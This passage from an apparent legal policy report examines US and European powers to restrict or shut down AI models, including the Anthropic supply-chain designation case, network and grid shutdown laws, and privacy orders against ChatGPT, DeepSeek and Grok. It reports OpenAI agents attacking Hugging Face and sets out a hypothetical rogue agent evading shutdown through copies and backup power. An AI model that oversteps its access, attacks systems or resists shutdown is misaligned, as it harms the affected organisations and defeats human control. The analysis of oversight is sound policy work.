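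The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. The department reconsidered the designation internally and upheld it in early June (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*). On 25 September the court ruled 2–1 for the department. It found that the designation stemmed from Anthropic's refusal of contract terms, not from its speech, according to the headline summary in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

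The judges disagreed about whether a supply chain risk requires bad intent. The majority used a neutral dictionary definition of "manipulate", to arrange or control something skilfully, and held that what matters is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Contract limits on how the military can use Claude could therefore count. Judge Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant deceptive acts by "nefarious actors". *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (CCIA, 2026) quotes both opinions; CCIA is a technology industry group that supported Anthropic in the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly argues that Congress's words describe a different kind of threat from the one the majority took from the dictionary definition.

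The text gave the majority some support, since the 2018 act does not require an adversary. But "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and maliciously adding unwanted functions, and words in such a list usually have related meanings. On the majority's reading, almost any supplier that enforces a limit on its product could qualify. Rozenshtein, who filed a brief supporting Anthropic, had called the designation "legally dubious" in June.

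On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The request was still pending in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

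### Why a procurement order cannot protect the public

A designation controls what the government buys and installs. The section 3252 designation kept Anthropic out of contracts for national security systems, but it gave nobody the power to stop a hospital, a bank or a hacker from using Claude. Anthropic still released Fable 5 to the public in June, while the D.C. Circuit was considering the case. Parts of the government also kept using the company's technology. Lin cited press reports that the NSA and NASA were deploying Mythos that spring.

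Procurement officials can act quickly within government. On 27 February, within hours of Trump's post, the federal personnel office blocked Claude for its staff, and the General Services Administration suspended it on a shared government platform. If a model were leaking data or damaging files, blocking access this way would be a useful first step. The Department of War, by contrast, allowed 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, and Hegseth expected Anthropic to keep providing its services in the meantime. Such a long transition makes sense for replacing a supplier, but not for removing a product that officials believe might suddenly endanger troops.

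A designation can also put financial pressure on a developer. Anthropic estimated that the government's actions would cost it billions of dollars in 2026, but most of that pressure came from the wider ban on dealing with military contractors, which turned out to have no legal basis. A company might repair its public model under such a threat, but the agency would be using a purchasing decision to obtain something that procurement law does not let it order. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued that a department that dislikes a product can choose not to buy it.

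### The Defense Production Act

Before the designation, Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make Anthropic supply Claude without the two restrictions. Lin pointed out that this would have treated the company as essential to national security a few days before the department declared it a danger.

The act's main power lets the government require a company to accept a defence contract and fill it before other customers' orders. Under Commerce Department rules, a company can generally refuse such an order if it does not normally supply the product or service. This would make it hard to order a developer to build a new safeguard, but easier to order it to supply more of a model it already sells.

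The act also lets the government demand information, which could be more useful in an emergency. In October 2023 President Biden used this power to require developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests. Critics thought he was stretching a power meant for studying the defence industry, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A narrower demand, for the logs and test results of one model already in military use, might be easier to defend. It could give government testers records that CAISI can request but not compel developers to hand over.

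It is less certain whether the act can compel a halt. It allows the president to "allocate" materials, services and facilities for national defence, and the Commerce rules mention directives that require a company to stop or reduce production. During the Second World War the government used a similar power to close most American gold mines, to free miners and equipment for metals the war effort needed.

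Those mines closed because of a shortage, not because gold was dangerous. The act bars the president from controlling general civilian distribution of a material unless the material is scarce and essential to defence, and defence needs for it cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption. A hosted model is not scarce in this sense, because serving one customer does not use it up, but the computing power that runs it may be. An official could therefore order a cloud company to move its chips from a commercial model to defence work, which would slow or stop the model. If the real reason for the order was a jailbreak, the developer could argue that the shortage was a pretext.

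### Technical advice and judicial deference

None of these powers requires the decision-maker to have CAISI or the NSA test the model. An official can consult them, but can also rely on a colleague's memo, as Hegseth did. If the memo is wrong, a judge may be the first person outside the government who can reject it, and judges are reluctant to do so on national security matters. CCIA quotes the D.C. Circuit's view that "assessments of national security" call for "more deference" from the courts.

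Courts have good reasons to defer to the government here. Judges cannot run their own tests, the best evidence may be secret, and officials sometimes have to act before anyone can prove that a danger is real. A mistaken court order could do more harm than a mistaken designation. In April, while the United States was at war, the D.C. Circuit weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI, and refused to intervene. The case for deference is weaker when a government order affects a model in general use, because millions of customers could lose a service.

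Lin accepted that officials deserve deference but checked whether secrecy or urgency applied. The government had filed its entire record in open court, so secrecy had not prevented it from showing Anthropic the memo beforehand. It also had no urgent need to act, because the models in use had already passed the department's tests and the department decides when to install a new one. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California concluded that the company "could have readily dispelled" the memo's central error.

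In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the department should have given Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker, notice and the unclassified evidence before labelling it a "Chinese military company", because the department had shown no particular need for haste. But the court left the label in place while officials corrected the procedure. An AI developer that won on the same grounds could still have to keep its model offline in the meantime.

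The same court's decision against Anthropic shows how a broad statute can make technical evidence less important. Once the majority accepted that contract restrictions could themselves be a supply chain risk, the department no longer needed to prove that Anthropic could sabotage Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the department's conclusion. At the hearing in May, the judges had also asked about the technology's "black box" nature, according to Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation. If a court treats uncertainty about a model's inner workings as evidence of danger, officials could use that uncertainty against any developer, because nobody can yet fully explain how an advanced model reaches its answers.

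The government would have a better claim to urgency in a sudden jailbreak than it had in the contract dispute, and it might have secret evidence about who was using the jailbreak. Lin's reasoning would still support showing the developer any unclassified evidence and giving it a few hours to respond, because the developer may be the only party that can quickly spot a technical mistake. A court is unlikely to correct such a mistake in time, since even Lin's first injunction came 17 days after Anthropic sued.

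## Telecommunications and electricity powers

If a developer cannot or will not withdraw a hosted model, officials may try to shut down the data centre that runs it, the network that connects it to users, or the electricity supply that both need. The companies that provide these services usually cannot change how the model responds to a request, so they can only cut it off. American law gives the president a wartime power to close communications networks and the Energy Secretary emergency powers over the electricity grid, but Congress did not write these provisions with AI in mind.

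### Six steps from monitoring to a power cut

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses to an out-of-control system as a ladder of six steps.

| Step | Action | Who acts | What may prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the system | Developer, or the firm that deploys the model | Nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntarily disconnect it from networks and cancel its passwords | Developer or cloud company | Nobody has a full list of its accounts |
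| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer does not control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses, or officials cannot reach it |
| 5 | Force network companies to cut the connection | Internet carriers, exchanges and the data-centre operator | Many companies have to act, under unsuitable or untested laws |
| 6 | Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running |

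Officials would need the sixth step only if the others had failed. The paper lists ways this could happen: the developer is unwilling or unable to act, the system has compromised the developer's controls, or people cannot agree quickly enough that the system is out of control. The argument concerns a moderately dangerous system running on machines that someone has located. It does not depend on a threat to civilisation, because officials facing one might ignore the law. In the paper's hypothetical case, the agent has broken into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals.

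### Closing a network under section 706

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. 606) gives the president separate powers over radio and wire communications. The table follows the text in the U.S. Code.

| | Radio | Wire |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The president proclaims a war, a threat of war, a public peril, a disaster or another national emergency, or acts to preserve US neutrality | The president proclaims a war or threat of war involving the United States |
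| What the president may close | Radio stations, and transmitting devices suitable for navigation beyond five miles | Any facility or station for wire communication |
| End | No fixed limit | Six months after the war or threat ends, or earlier if Congress chooses |

Data centres connect to the internet mostly through fibre-optic cables, so the wire power is the relevant one. Congress added it in January 1942, and a congressional committee report on the bill confirms that the president could use it only during a war or threat of war. A foreign military's use of a model against American power stations might meet that condition, but a jailbreak found by a researcher would not.

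The president would have wide discretion. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) notes that the act defines neither "war" nor "national emergency". Courts have been reluctant to question a president's judgement on this. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *How terminological ambiguities in Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934* cites a 1919 Supreme Court decision on the wartime takeover of telephone lines, in which the court held that judges could not review an alleged abuse of the president's discretion.

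Some lawyers have looked to the radio power instead, because any national emergency can trigger it. Rosenzweig (2012), in *The Internet "Kill Switch" Debate*, reports the argument that the power covers computers because they emit electromagnetic radiation. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, also list it as a possible way to seize or shut down servers, though they think the government is unlikely to use it.

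The statute's wording makes this argument weak. The phrase about all devices that emit radiation applies to the power to suspend or amend regulations. The power to close devices covers only devices suitable for navigation beyond five miles. Congress clarified this part of the act in 1951 to deal with equipment that might help an enemy navigate, and a server does not do that.

It is easier to argue that the wire power covers the internet, because the act's definition of wire communication includes the facilities and services that support a transmission. That seems to cover fibre cables and internet exchanges. Rosenzweig reports that in 2010 a Homeland Security official told Congress that section 706 and other laws already addressed the president's emergency powers. Others doubt that a 1934 law covers the internet. Jessica Rosenworcel, a former head of the Federal Communications Commission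 (FCC), noted that nobody had directly applied it to the internet (Next TV's *Rosenworcel Warns of Potential Presidential Ability to Shut Down the Internet*). Laura West calls existing law "wholly inadequate" for isolating or shutting down computers during a massive cyberattack.

It is also unclear whether telecommunications powers cover a data centre's servers, since they mainly compute and only the network equipment transmits. The government might not need to settle that question, because closing the cables would cut off the model's users even if the servers kept running.

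Officials have less clear authority to order a measure milder than closure. Opderbeck, in *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?*, quotes a Senate committee that believed the president could shut down a network but was unsure whether he could order "a lesser action", such as blocking one malicious pattern of traffic. In an early opinion on radio, the Justice Department reasoned that a president who could take over a station could also merely stop it from sending harmful messages. If the same reasoning applies to wires, officials could tell network companies to block one AI service without disrupting the rest of the internet. They still could not use section 706 to make a developer build a new filter.

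The section does not require technical advice about the model. The president has delegated the power to the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, who can use it once the president has made the necessary proclamation. That office coordinates science policy and does not test models. The penalties are out of date. A company that disobeys faces a fine of at most $5,000, although an individual can go to prison for a year.

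The president must compensate owners when the government uses or controls their equipment, but the section does not expressly provide payment for a closure. A bill from Anna Eshoo, then a member of Congress, would have compensated both providers and their customers, but it did not pass. According to the Office of Rep. Eshoo's *Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*, the bill would also have set a 48-hour period that congressional leaders could agree to extend, and required an audit report after every order.

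A president has used section 706 on radio. The notes in the U.S. Code record an order on the control of radio stations dated 10 December 1941, three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, so JURIST is wrong to state that no president has ever used the section. But an order against a data centre would have no close precedent, and the network companies would have to decide within hours whether it was lawful.

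### Why the FCC has little power over AI services

The FCC licenses radio transmitters and regulates telephone companies. Its authority over other services depends on whether they are telecommunications services or information services under the Telecommunications Act of 1996. The commission can impose extensive duties on providers of telecommunications services, which carry a customer's messages unchanged. It has much less power over information services, which store, process or generate information.

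In January 2025 the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit ruled that broadband internet access is an information service. This ended the Federal Communications Commission's attempt to impose net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. The case did not concern AI, but a chatbot resembles a telephone line even less than broadband does, because it generates text. The commission also lost its best argument for using authority over internet connections to regulate the services people reach through them.

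The ruling may also weaken the president's powers. Opderbeck warned that if the FCC won wide jurisdiction over the internet, section 706 might reach further. One part of that section lets the president give certain communications priority during a war, but only on a "carrier". Broadband companies now have a better argument that they are not carriers. The part that lets the president close wire facilities does not use the word "carrier", so the ruling affects it less.

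The FCC can still act when someone uses AI in a medium that it regulates. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received telephone calls with an AI imitation of President Biden's voice. The FCC fined the political consultant behind the calls and settled with the telephone company that carried them. It did not restrict the software that produced the voice. In a similar emergency, the FCC could help stop the calls, but the model would stay available for other uses.

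An executive order has told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national transparency standard for AI that would override state laws, according to LawAI. A president cannot give the FCC jurisdiction that Congress has not granted, and even a valid transparency standard would not let the agency take a model offline.

### The Covered List

In one area, the FCC uses a national security power without making the security judgement itself. Under the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019, it keeps a "Covered List" of communications equipment and services that pose an unacceptable risk to national security. It must base each entry solely on a finding by one of the sources named in the act: interagency groups with security expertise, national security agencies such as the NSA, the Commerce Department acting under the 2019 order on foreign-adversary technology,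 or Congress.

When the commission lists a product, companies can no longer buy it with certain federal subsidies. The commission also refuses to authorise new equipment on the list, and manufacturers need that authorisation to sell most electronic devices in the United States. If the body that made the finding reverses it, the commission must remove the entry. The June order against Anthropic did not provide for the restriction to end if the technical finding was reversed.

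The FCC listed Kaspersky's security products in March 2022, relying on the Department of Homeland Security's 2017 instruction to federal agencies, so its own staff did not need to examine the software. The commission can also act quickly once it has a finding. In December 2025 it added foreign-made drones to the list within days of receiving one.

Because of this division of work, a listed manufacturer that disputes a finding gains little by showing its evidence to the FCC, which has no authority to reach a different conclusion. The FCC still makes its own decisions about how far a restriction extends. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit upheld the listing of cameras from two Chinese companies but threw out, as too broad, the FCC's definition of "critical infrastructure", which determined where people could not use the cameras.

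The Covered List could not deal with most AI emergencies because it covers only equipment and services essential to broadband. A listing also does not switch off products that customers already have. An AI law modeled on the list would need faster updates, because a finding about a jailbreak may be wrong the day after the developer repairs it, while findings about a supplier's ties to China may hold for years.

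### Electricity orders that keep the power on

The Energy Department has two main emergency powers over the grid, both in the Federal Power Act. Section 202(c) applies during a war, or when the department finds an emergency such as a surge in demand or a shortage of electricity. The department can then order power companies, without notice or a hearing, to connect facilities and to generate, deliver or transmit electricity. An order that conflicts with environmental law lapses after 90 days unless the department renews it. The department has recently used this power to keep old coal plants running.

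Section 215A, which Congress added in 2015, lets the Energy Secretary order whatever emergency measures are necessary to protect or restore the grid's reliability. The president must first identify a "grid security emergency" in writing, meaning that a cyberattack, an electromagnetic pulse, a solar storm or a physical attack has disrupted critical parts of the grid or is about to. The orders can go to grid reliability bodies and to any owner, operator or user of critical electric infrastructure. They last up to 15 days, and the secretary can renew them if the president finds that the emergency continues.

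Neither power is meant to control what a customer does with electricity. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) explains that the grid's rules do not cover activity inside a computing facility that endangers people thousands of miles away. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly in such a case.

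Section 215A may offer a narrow exception if an AI agent is attacking the grid. Disconnecting the data centre the attack comes from could count as a measure to protect reliability, and a very large data centre might qualify as a user of critical electric infrastructure. Nobody has tested that reading in court. The exception would not apply if the agent were attacking banks or hospitals. The Energy Department's expertise is also in power systems, not AI models.

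State law has a similar gap. Utilities can disconnect customers who do not pay or whose equipment is unsafe, but these grounds do not cover a dangerous computer program. A Texas law from 2025 requires very large new customers to install equipment that lets the grid operator reduce their supply when it has to order blackouts. This equipment could physically disconnect an AI data centre, but the law allows its use only when electricity runs short.

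### Backup power and the route through the courts

A data centre disconnected from the grid may keep running on backup generators. Hale (2026), in *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*, reported that in July 2026 the Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to use their generators during a heatwave to leave more grid power for air conditioning.

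Colgan and colleagues list five ways a shutdown order could fail. One is backup power, which kept data centres running in two recent events after they lost their grid connection. Another is that the agent may be hard to find, because running a model takes much less computing power than training one and many smaller, less visible sites could do it. The five also include several legal and institutional uncertainties. Colgan and colleagues concede that a power cut is unlikely to work if the system can resume elsewhere before officials finish issuing the order.

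The paper regards the courts as the realistic route if the companies involved will not act voluntarily. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without first hearing the other side, normally for up to 14 days. The government would still need a legal claim, such as that someone was using the site for fraud or computer crime, and would have to persuade a judge who probably knows little about AI. According to Heatmap, the process could take long enough for a rogue agent to spread.

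A court order has an important advantage over an order to a utility because the judge can address the data centre's operator. The operator controls the backup generators as well as the grid supply and may be able to switch off one customer's machines while leaving the others on. That would be the fourth step on the ladder rather than the sixth, and officials would not have to rely on a strained reading of electricity law to take it. But the operator may not know what its customers are running, so investigators would have to identify the right machines before asking for the order.

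### Other users of the same networks

The dangerous model may share a data centre with machines that hold hospital records or run a city's emergency dispatch system, and the owners of those machines may never have used the model. Closing a network exchange could affect even more people, since emergency call centres increasingly rely on internet-based networks. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) warns that disruption at data centres could set off cascading failures in other critical systems.

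Disconnecting data centres suddenly can also endanger the grid. In July 2024, 60 data centres in northern Virginia dropped off the grid simultaneously and switched to their own generators after safety equipment detected a voltage disturbance. The sudden fall in demand left a huge surplus of electricity, according to C3 Newsmag's *Big Tech's data center boom poses new risk to US grid operators*. 404 Media reported that on another occasion, lights flickered from Washington to Chicago when a single data centre disconnected. Grid operators could reduce this danger by lowering the load gradually, but that would take longer.

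A more precise order would also cause some of this harm. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky warn in *Load-Bearing* (2026) that AI is becoming integral to American critical infrastructure faster than operators are learning to manage the risks. A water company that relies on a model loses it whether the developer withdraws the model or a utility cuts the power. But a developer can usually warn its customers and exempt a few. A power cut can also erase data in the machines' working memory that investigators might need to find out what the system did.

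### Last resort or distraction

The best argument for keeping network and power cuts available is that a developer cannot stop other people's copies of a model whose weights it has licensed or published. If a dangerous copy is running in a known data centre, officials may still be able to stop it by cutting the centre's power or network connection. Rosenzweig records a related argument from the debate over internet shutdowns. Private companies usually have good reasons to stop an attack themselves, but the government may know about a planned attack that the companies do not, or the companies may decline to act on a warning.

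Opponents in that debate answered that orders would arrive too late and that governments could abuse them. Rosenzweig pointed to Egypt, where the government had recently cut internet access during protests. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law similarly cites Turkey, which restricted social media after the arrest of Istanbul's mayor in March 2025. A president who could disconnect whole facilities by order alone could easily misuse that power against a news site or political opponent on the same network. This is a strong reason to require a judge's approval, or at least a quick review afterwards.

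Another, practical objection is that an official facing a jailbreak usually wants the model to refuse certain requests, which only somebody with control of the model can arrange. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that advanced systems run across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull". OpenAI began work on automatic shutdown procedures for severe problems after its agents attacked Hugging Face. A shutdown proposal in Congress likewise relies on the AI company to disable its own system, according to DW. Hale's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026) reports that the British government has rejected calls for an AI kill switch.

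The incidents of 2026 mostly support turning to the developer first. In June, Anthropic took two models offline in under five hours, and in July OpenAI traced the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents. The case for cutting power rests so far on an invented scenario, but preparing for it need not take much away from work with developers. Governments could keep a current list of who runs each large data centre and how to reach them at night, and operators could practise isolating one customer's machines. Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision.

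## Consumer protection, product safety and data protection powers

Agencies that protect consumers and personal data can act against the company that runs a model, whereas network and electricity regulators mostly deal with that company's suppliers. Some of these agencies can act quickly. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority issued an emergency order against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek two days after sending its developers a first set of questions. But these agencies enforce laws on deception, physical injury and personal data, so the legal reason for an order may have little to do with what makes a model dangerous.

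### From complaint to restraining order

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main US consumer protection agency. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. To stop such a practice immediately, the FTC must ask a federal judge for a temporary restraining order under section 13(b).

A June 2026 case shows the steps. The FTC suspected that a group of companies called Genesis Tech was hiding recurring charges in its fitness and self-help apps and making it hard to cancel. The commissioners voted 2–0 to sue 15 companies and eight individuals, according to Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Cracks Down on Alleged Quarter Billion Dollar Subscription Trap Enterprise* (2026). The agency's lawyers filed a complaint in California and asked the judge to act before the defendants knew about the case. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District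 of California issued a sealed order dated 4 June, *Ex Parte Temporary Restraining Order as Modified with Asset Freeze* (2026), which froze assets and told the defendants to explain why the court should not issue a longer preliminary injunction. The FTC announced the case on 17 June.

Under section 13(b), the judge weighs the interests on both sides and the FTC's chances of winning (OpenJurist). If the FTC has not yet filed a complaint, it must do so within at most 20 days or the order dissolves. The evidence can be preliminary. In an August 2026 order, the judge needed only "good cause to believe" that the defendants had broken section 5 and were likely to do so again (FTC, 2026).

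*Will the FTC Need to Rethink its Enforcement Playbook?* (Linebaugh, 2019) describes an appeals court ruling that the FTC must show that a defendant "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, so past misconduct alone is not enough. A developer that fixed a jailbreak on the day it was reported could argue that there was no current or imminent violation for a judge to stop.

Judges can act quickly once they have a complaint. The FTC's *Litigation Status Report June 2026* (2026) lists a merger case in which the court issued a restraining order one day after the FTC sued. Most of the delay comes earlier, while staff gather evidence. A well-known AI developer is unlikely to hide its money overnight, so a judge would have less reason to keep the case secret from it and would probably give it at least a few hours to respond.

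### Proving deception or unfairness

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. Advertising safeguards that the developer knows are broken could fit this definition. The obvious remedy would be to stop the advertising, but that would not make the model any safer.

Unfairness relates more directly to danger. Under section 5(n) of the *Federal Trade Commission Act* (GovInfo, 2020), a practice can be unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A chatbot that encourages children to harm themselves could meet this test. To prove that it does, the FTC would need to know how often the chatbot encourages self-harm and whether a filter could prevent this without spoiling the product for everyone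 else.

Unfairness would be harder to use against a model that helps hackers, because other people cause the injury by misusing the product. The FTC's current leadership has rejected a similar argument in a case against Rytr, which sold an AI writing service. In 2024 the agency argued that Rytr gave users the means to produce fake customer reviews, and the company accepted an order not to offer a review-writing service. The commissioners cancelled the order in December 2025, again by 2–0, according to JD Supra's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider*. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, reports that the commissioners found no valid section 5 violation in the original complaint. Mondaq's *The FTC enters new chapter in its approach to artificial intelligence* quotes the commissioners' objection to banning a tool "merely because of the possibility that someone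 might use it for fraud".

That rule is sensible for a writing tool with many harmless uses. But a jailbreak report also describes what someone might do with a tool, and officials may have to act before anyone has done it. A later commission could return to the broader theory, because the agency itself, not a court, made the Rytr decision.

Most of the FTC's AI cases have concerned sales claims. In the three cases described here, the FTC did not have to show that a model was dangerous. A court halted Automators, which promised high returns from "artificial intelligence-integrated" online shops, according to State AG Report's *FTC Action Halts Alleged AI-Powered Earnings Scheme*. The FTC also lists Ecommerce Empire Builders, a money-making scheme that a court put under a receiver. The agency sued Air AI on 25 August 2025 and filed an agreed order on 24 March 2026, according to Digital Policy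 Alert's *Federal Trade Commission filed stipulated order for injunction against Air AI Technologies*. The order banned the company from selling business opportunities. It also set an $18 million judgment, of which the operators will pay $50,000 because they cannot afford more, CFO Dive reported.

In December 2023, the FTC accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using an AI facial recognition system that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The settlement banned the company from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. The ban covered the technology that had caused the harm, but Rite Aid had already stopped using the system in 2020.

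Unlike CAISI, the FTC can compel companies to hand over records. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots. It has had an Office of Technology since 2023, but it is unclear how many of the staff could test an advanced model.

### Whether a model is a consumer product

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) deals with products that injure people, such as flammable toys and unstable furniture. Under section 12 of the Consumer Product Safety Act, it can sue over an "imminently hazardous consumer product", meaning one that presents an imminent and unreasonable risk of death, serious illness or severe injury. A judge can then order a temporary halt, a public warning or a recall.

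The CPSC can also order a recall itself under section 15, but it must first offer the company a hearing, and this process can be very slow. It sued Amazon in July 2021 over hazardous goods from outside sellers and took three years to rule that Amazon was responsible for recalling them. Most recalls are therefore voluntary. In April 2021 the CPSC publicly warned parents about Peloton's Tread+ treadmill, which had killed a child. Peloton resisted at first but agreed to a recall 18 days after the warning.

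Peloton's repair included new software that locked the treadmill after each use. The CPSC can clearly deal with software that makes a physical product dangerous, including the software in an AI teddy bear. A chatbot on a website is much harder to fit into the law, because the act defines a consumer product as an "article" that someone makes or distributes for consumers to use. "Article" suggests a physical object, and customers of a hosted model never receive the model.

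The definition could arguably be read more broadly. It includes component parts, so the agency might treat the remote model behind a talking toy as part of the toy. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida also let a mother sue over her son's suicide on the theory that the Character.AI chatbot app was a defectively designed product. But that case concerned state liability law, and no court has applied the CPSC's statute to a hosted chatbot. Even on the broader reading, the statute covers bodily injury and illness, not stolen data or an attack on a bank.

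The agency had roughly 500 employees in 2024, and its laboratory tests physical goods, so it could check whether a toy's battery catches fire much more easily than it could check whether a new safety classifier works.

### State attorneys general

Each US state has an attorney general who can enforce its consumer protection law and ask a court for an injunction. These officials do not need the FTC's agreement, so they can sue a developer even when the federal government chooses not to act. A company that does not want to run two versions of a product may change it nationwide to comply with an order from one large state.

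State attorneys general face some of the same limits as the FTC. In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold AI software to hospitals, over the company's claims that its product almost never made serious errors. The settlement required the company to disclose more about accuracy and risks, but the case was about what it had told its customers. State offices can hire outside experts, but an office that starts looking for one after an emergency begins will lose time.

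### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Data protection law gives European authorities a much more direct power over chatbots. Under Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an authority can temporarily limit or ban a company's processing of personal data. A hosted chatbot has to process whatever its users type, which often includes personal details, so the company may have to withdraw the whole service to comply.

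The Italian authority, the Garante, used this power against OpenAI in March 2023. On 20 March a bug in ChatGPT had shown some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI confirmed that the bug could also have exposed names, email addresses and the last four digits of payment cards, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). The Garante read about the bug in the press and opened an investigation.

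The Italian Data Protection Authority issued an order on 30 March, ten days after the leak. The order took effect when OpenAI received it, and the company blocked Italian users. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists four findings: OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, lacked a legal basis for training on that data, produced inaccurate information about people, and did not check users' ages.

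The Garante's president signed the order alone, and his colleagues ratified it on 8 April. A contributor to the mailing list of Nexa, an Italian internet research centre, complained that the president never explained in the order why the matter was too urgent for the four members to meet. Most of the alleged violations had existed since OpenAI launched ChatGPT four months earlier. The leak was a reason to act quickly on data security, but not obviously on the other alleged violations.

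The Garante and OpenAI met by video on 5 April. Six days later, in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), the Garante set nine conditions and offered to suspend the order once OpenAI had met the first seven. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, as ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023) reported, 29 days after the order.

OpenAI had by then published more information about training and added forms that let people object to the use of their data. New users had to enter a date of birth and existing users had to confirm their age, though a child could still lie. OpenAI had not found a way to reliably correct false statements about people, so it let them request deletion instead. None of the nine conditions concerned the bug that had prompted the investigation.

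In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for failing to report the leak to it. OpenAI appealed, and the court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under the GDPR, a company with a European base deals mainly with the authority in that country, and Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish office as such a base in February 2024. The court held that the Garante should then have handed the case to the Irish regulator. The judge did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law, although Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the ruling as overturning the substance of the decision.

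The court also pointed to Article 66 of the GDPR, which lets any national authority take provisional measures when people's rights need urgent protection. The Garante could therefore still act first in an emergency, but only within Italy and for at most three months.

### DeepSeek and an order the company can ignore

DeepSeek's chatbot gained millions of users within days in January 2025. After a complaint from the consumer group Altroconsumo, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, wrote to the two Chinese companies behind it on 28 January. It asked what data they collected, why, and whether they stored it in China, and gave them 20 days to answer. The Garante's president also wanted reassurance about children, bias and interference in elections, according to ThePrint.

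The companies replied on 30 January that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The same day, the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italians' data, as it announced in *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025). D'Ottavio's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation* explains that the chatbot's website was still open to Italians, which was enough to bring the companies under the GDPR. Their privacy policy stated that they kept the data in China.

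The order was fast but did not work well. Longo reports in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that the app had already disappeared from Italian app stores, but people who had downloaded it could still use it, and the website stayed available. The Garante wrote to an association of internet providers but could not require them to block the site, because Italian law allows such blocking for illegal betting and pirated football but not for breaches of privacy. OpenAI had cooperated in 2023, but Longo points out that a foreign company with no European office and little interest in the European market can defy the authority.

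DeepSeek was more cooperative with another Italian agency, the competition authority, which asked for less. The authority, which also enforces consumer law, had objected that DeepSeek did not properly warn users about "hallucinations", the false statements that chatbots produce. It closed the case on 16 December 2025 after the company offered commitments, according to GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*. The Italian Competition Authority (2026) announced that these included a permanent warning in Italian below the chat window and investment in reducing hallucinations.

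### Ireland's application over Grok

In an emergency, Ireland's Data Protection Commission can ask the High Court to suspend, restrict or prohibit a company's use of personal data under section 134 of the Data Protection Act 2018. It first did so on 8 August 2024, against the social network X, which was using Europeans' public posts to train the chatbot Grok.

X agreed that day to stop using posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August, according to the Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024). On 4 September, X made the promise permanent and the court closed the case. According to a statement by the Data Protection Commission (2024), the judge had accepted that the matter was urgent because X had introduced protective measures only months after the processing began, and not for all users at once.

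The court stage took a day, but it came three months after X started using the posts and after long discussions with the regulator. The agreement limited what X could do with the data but did not require any change to how Grok answered users, so a regulator worried about those answers would have needed a different measure.

### The Grok images of January 2026

Such a case arose at the end of 2025, when X users began asking Grok to undress women in photographs. The chatbot posted the altered images publicly, so officials could see the harm without a testing laboratory. One analysis of 24 hours in early January counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudified images an hour. Some of the people in Grok's images appeared to be children.

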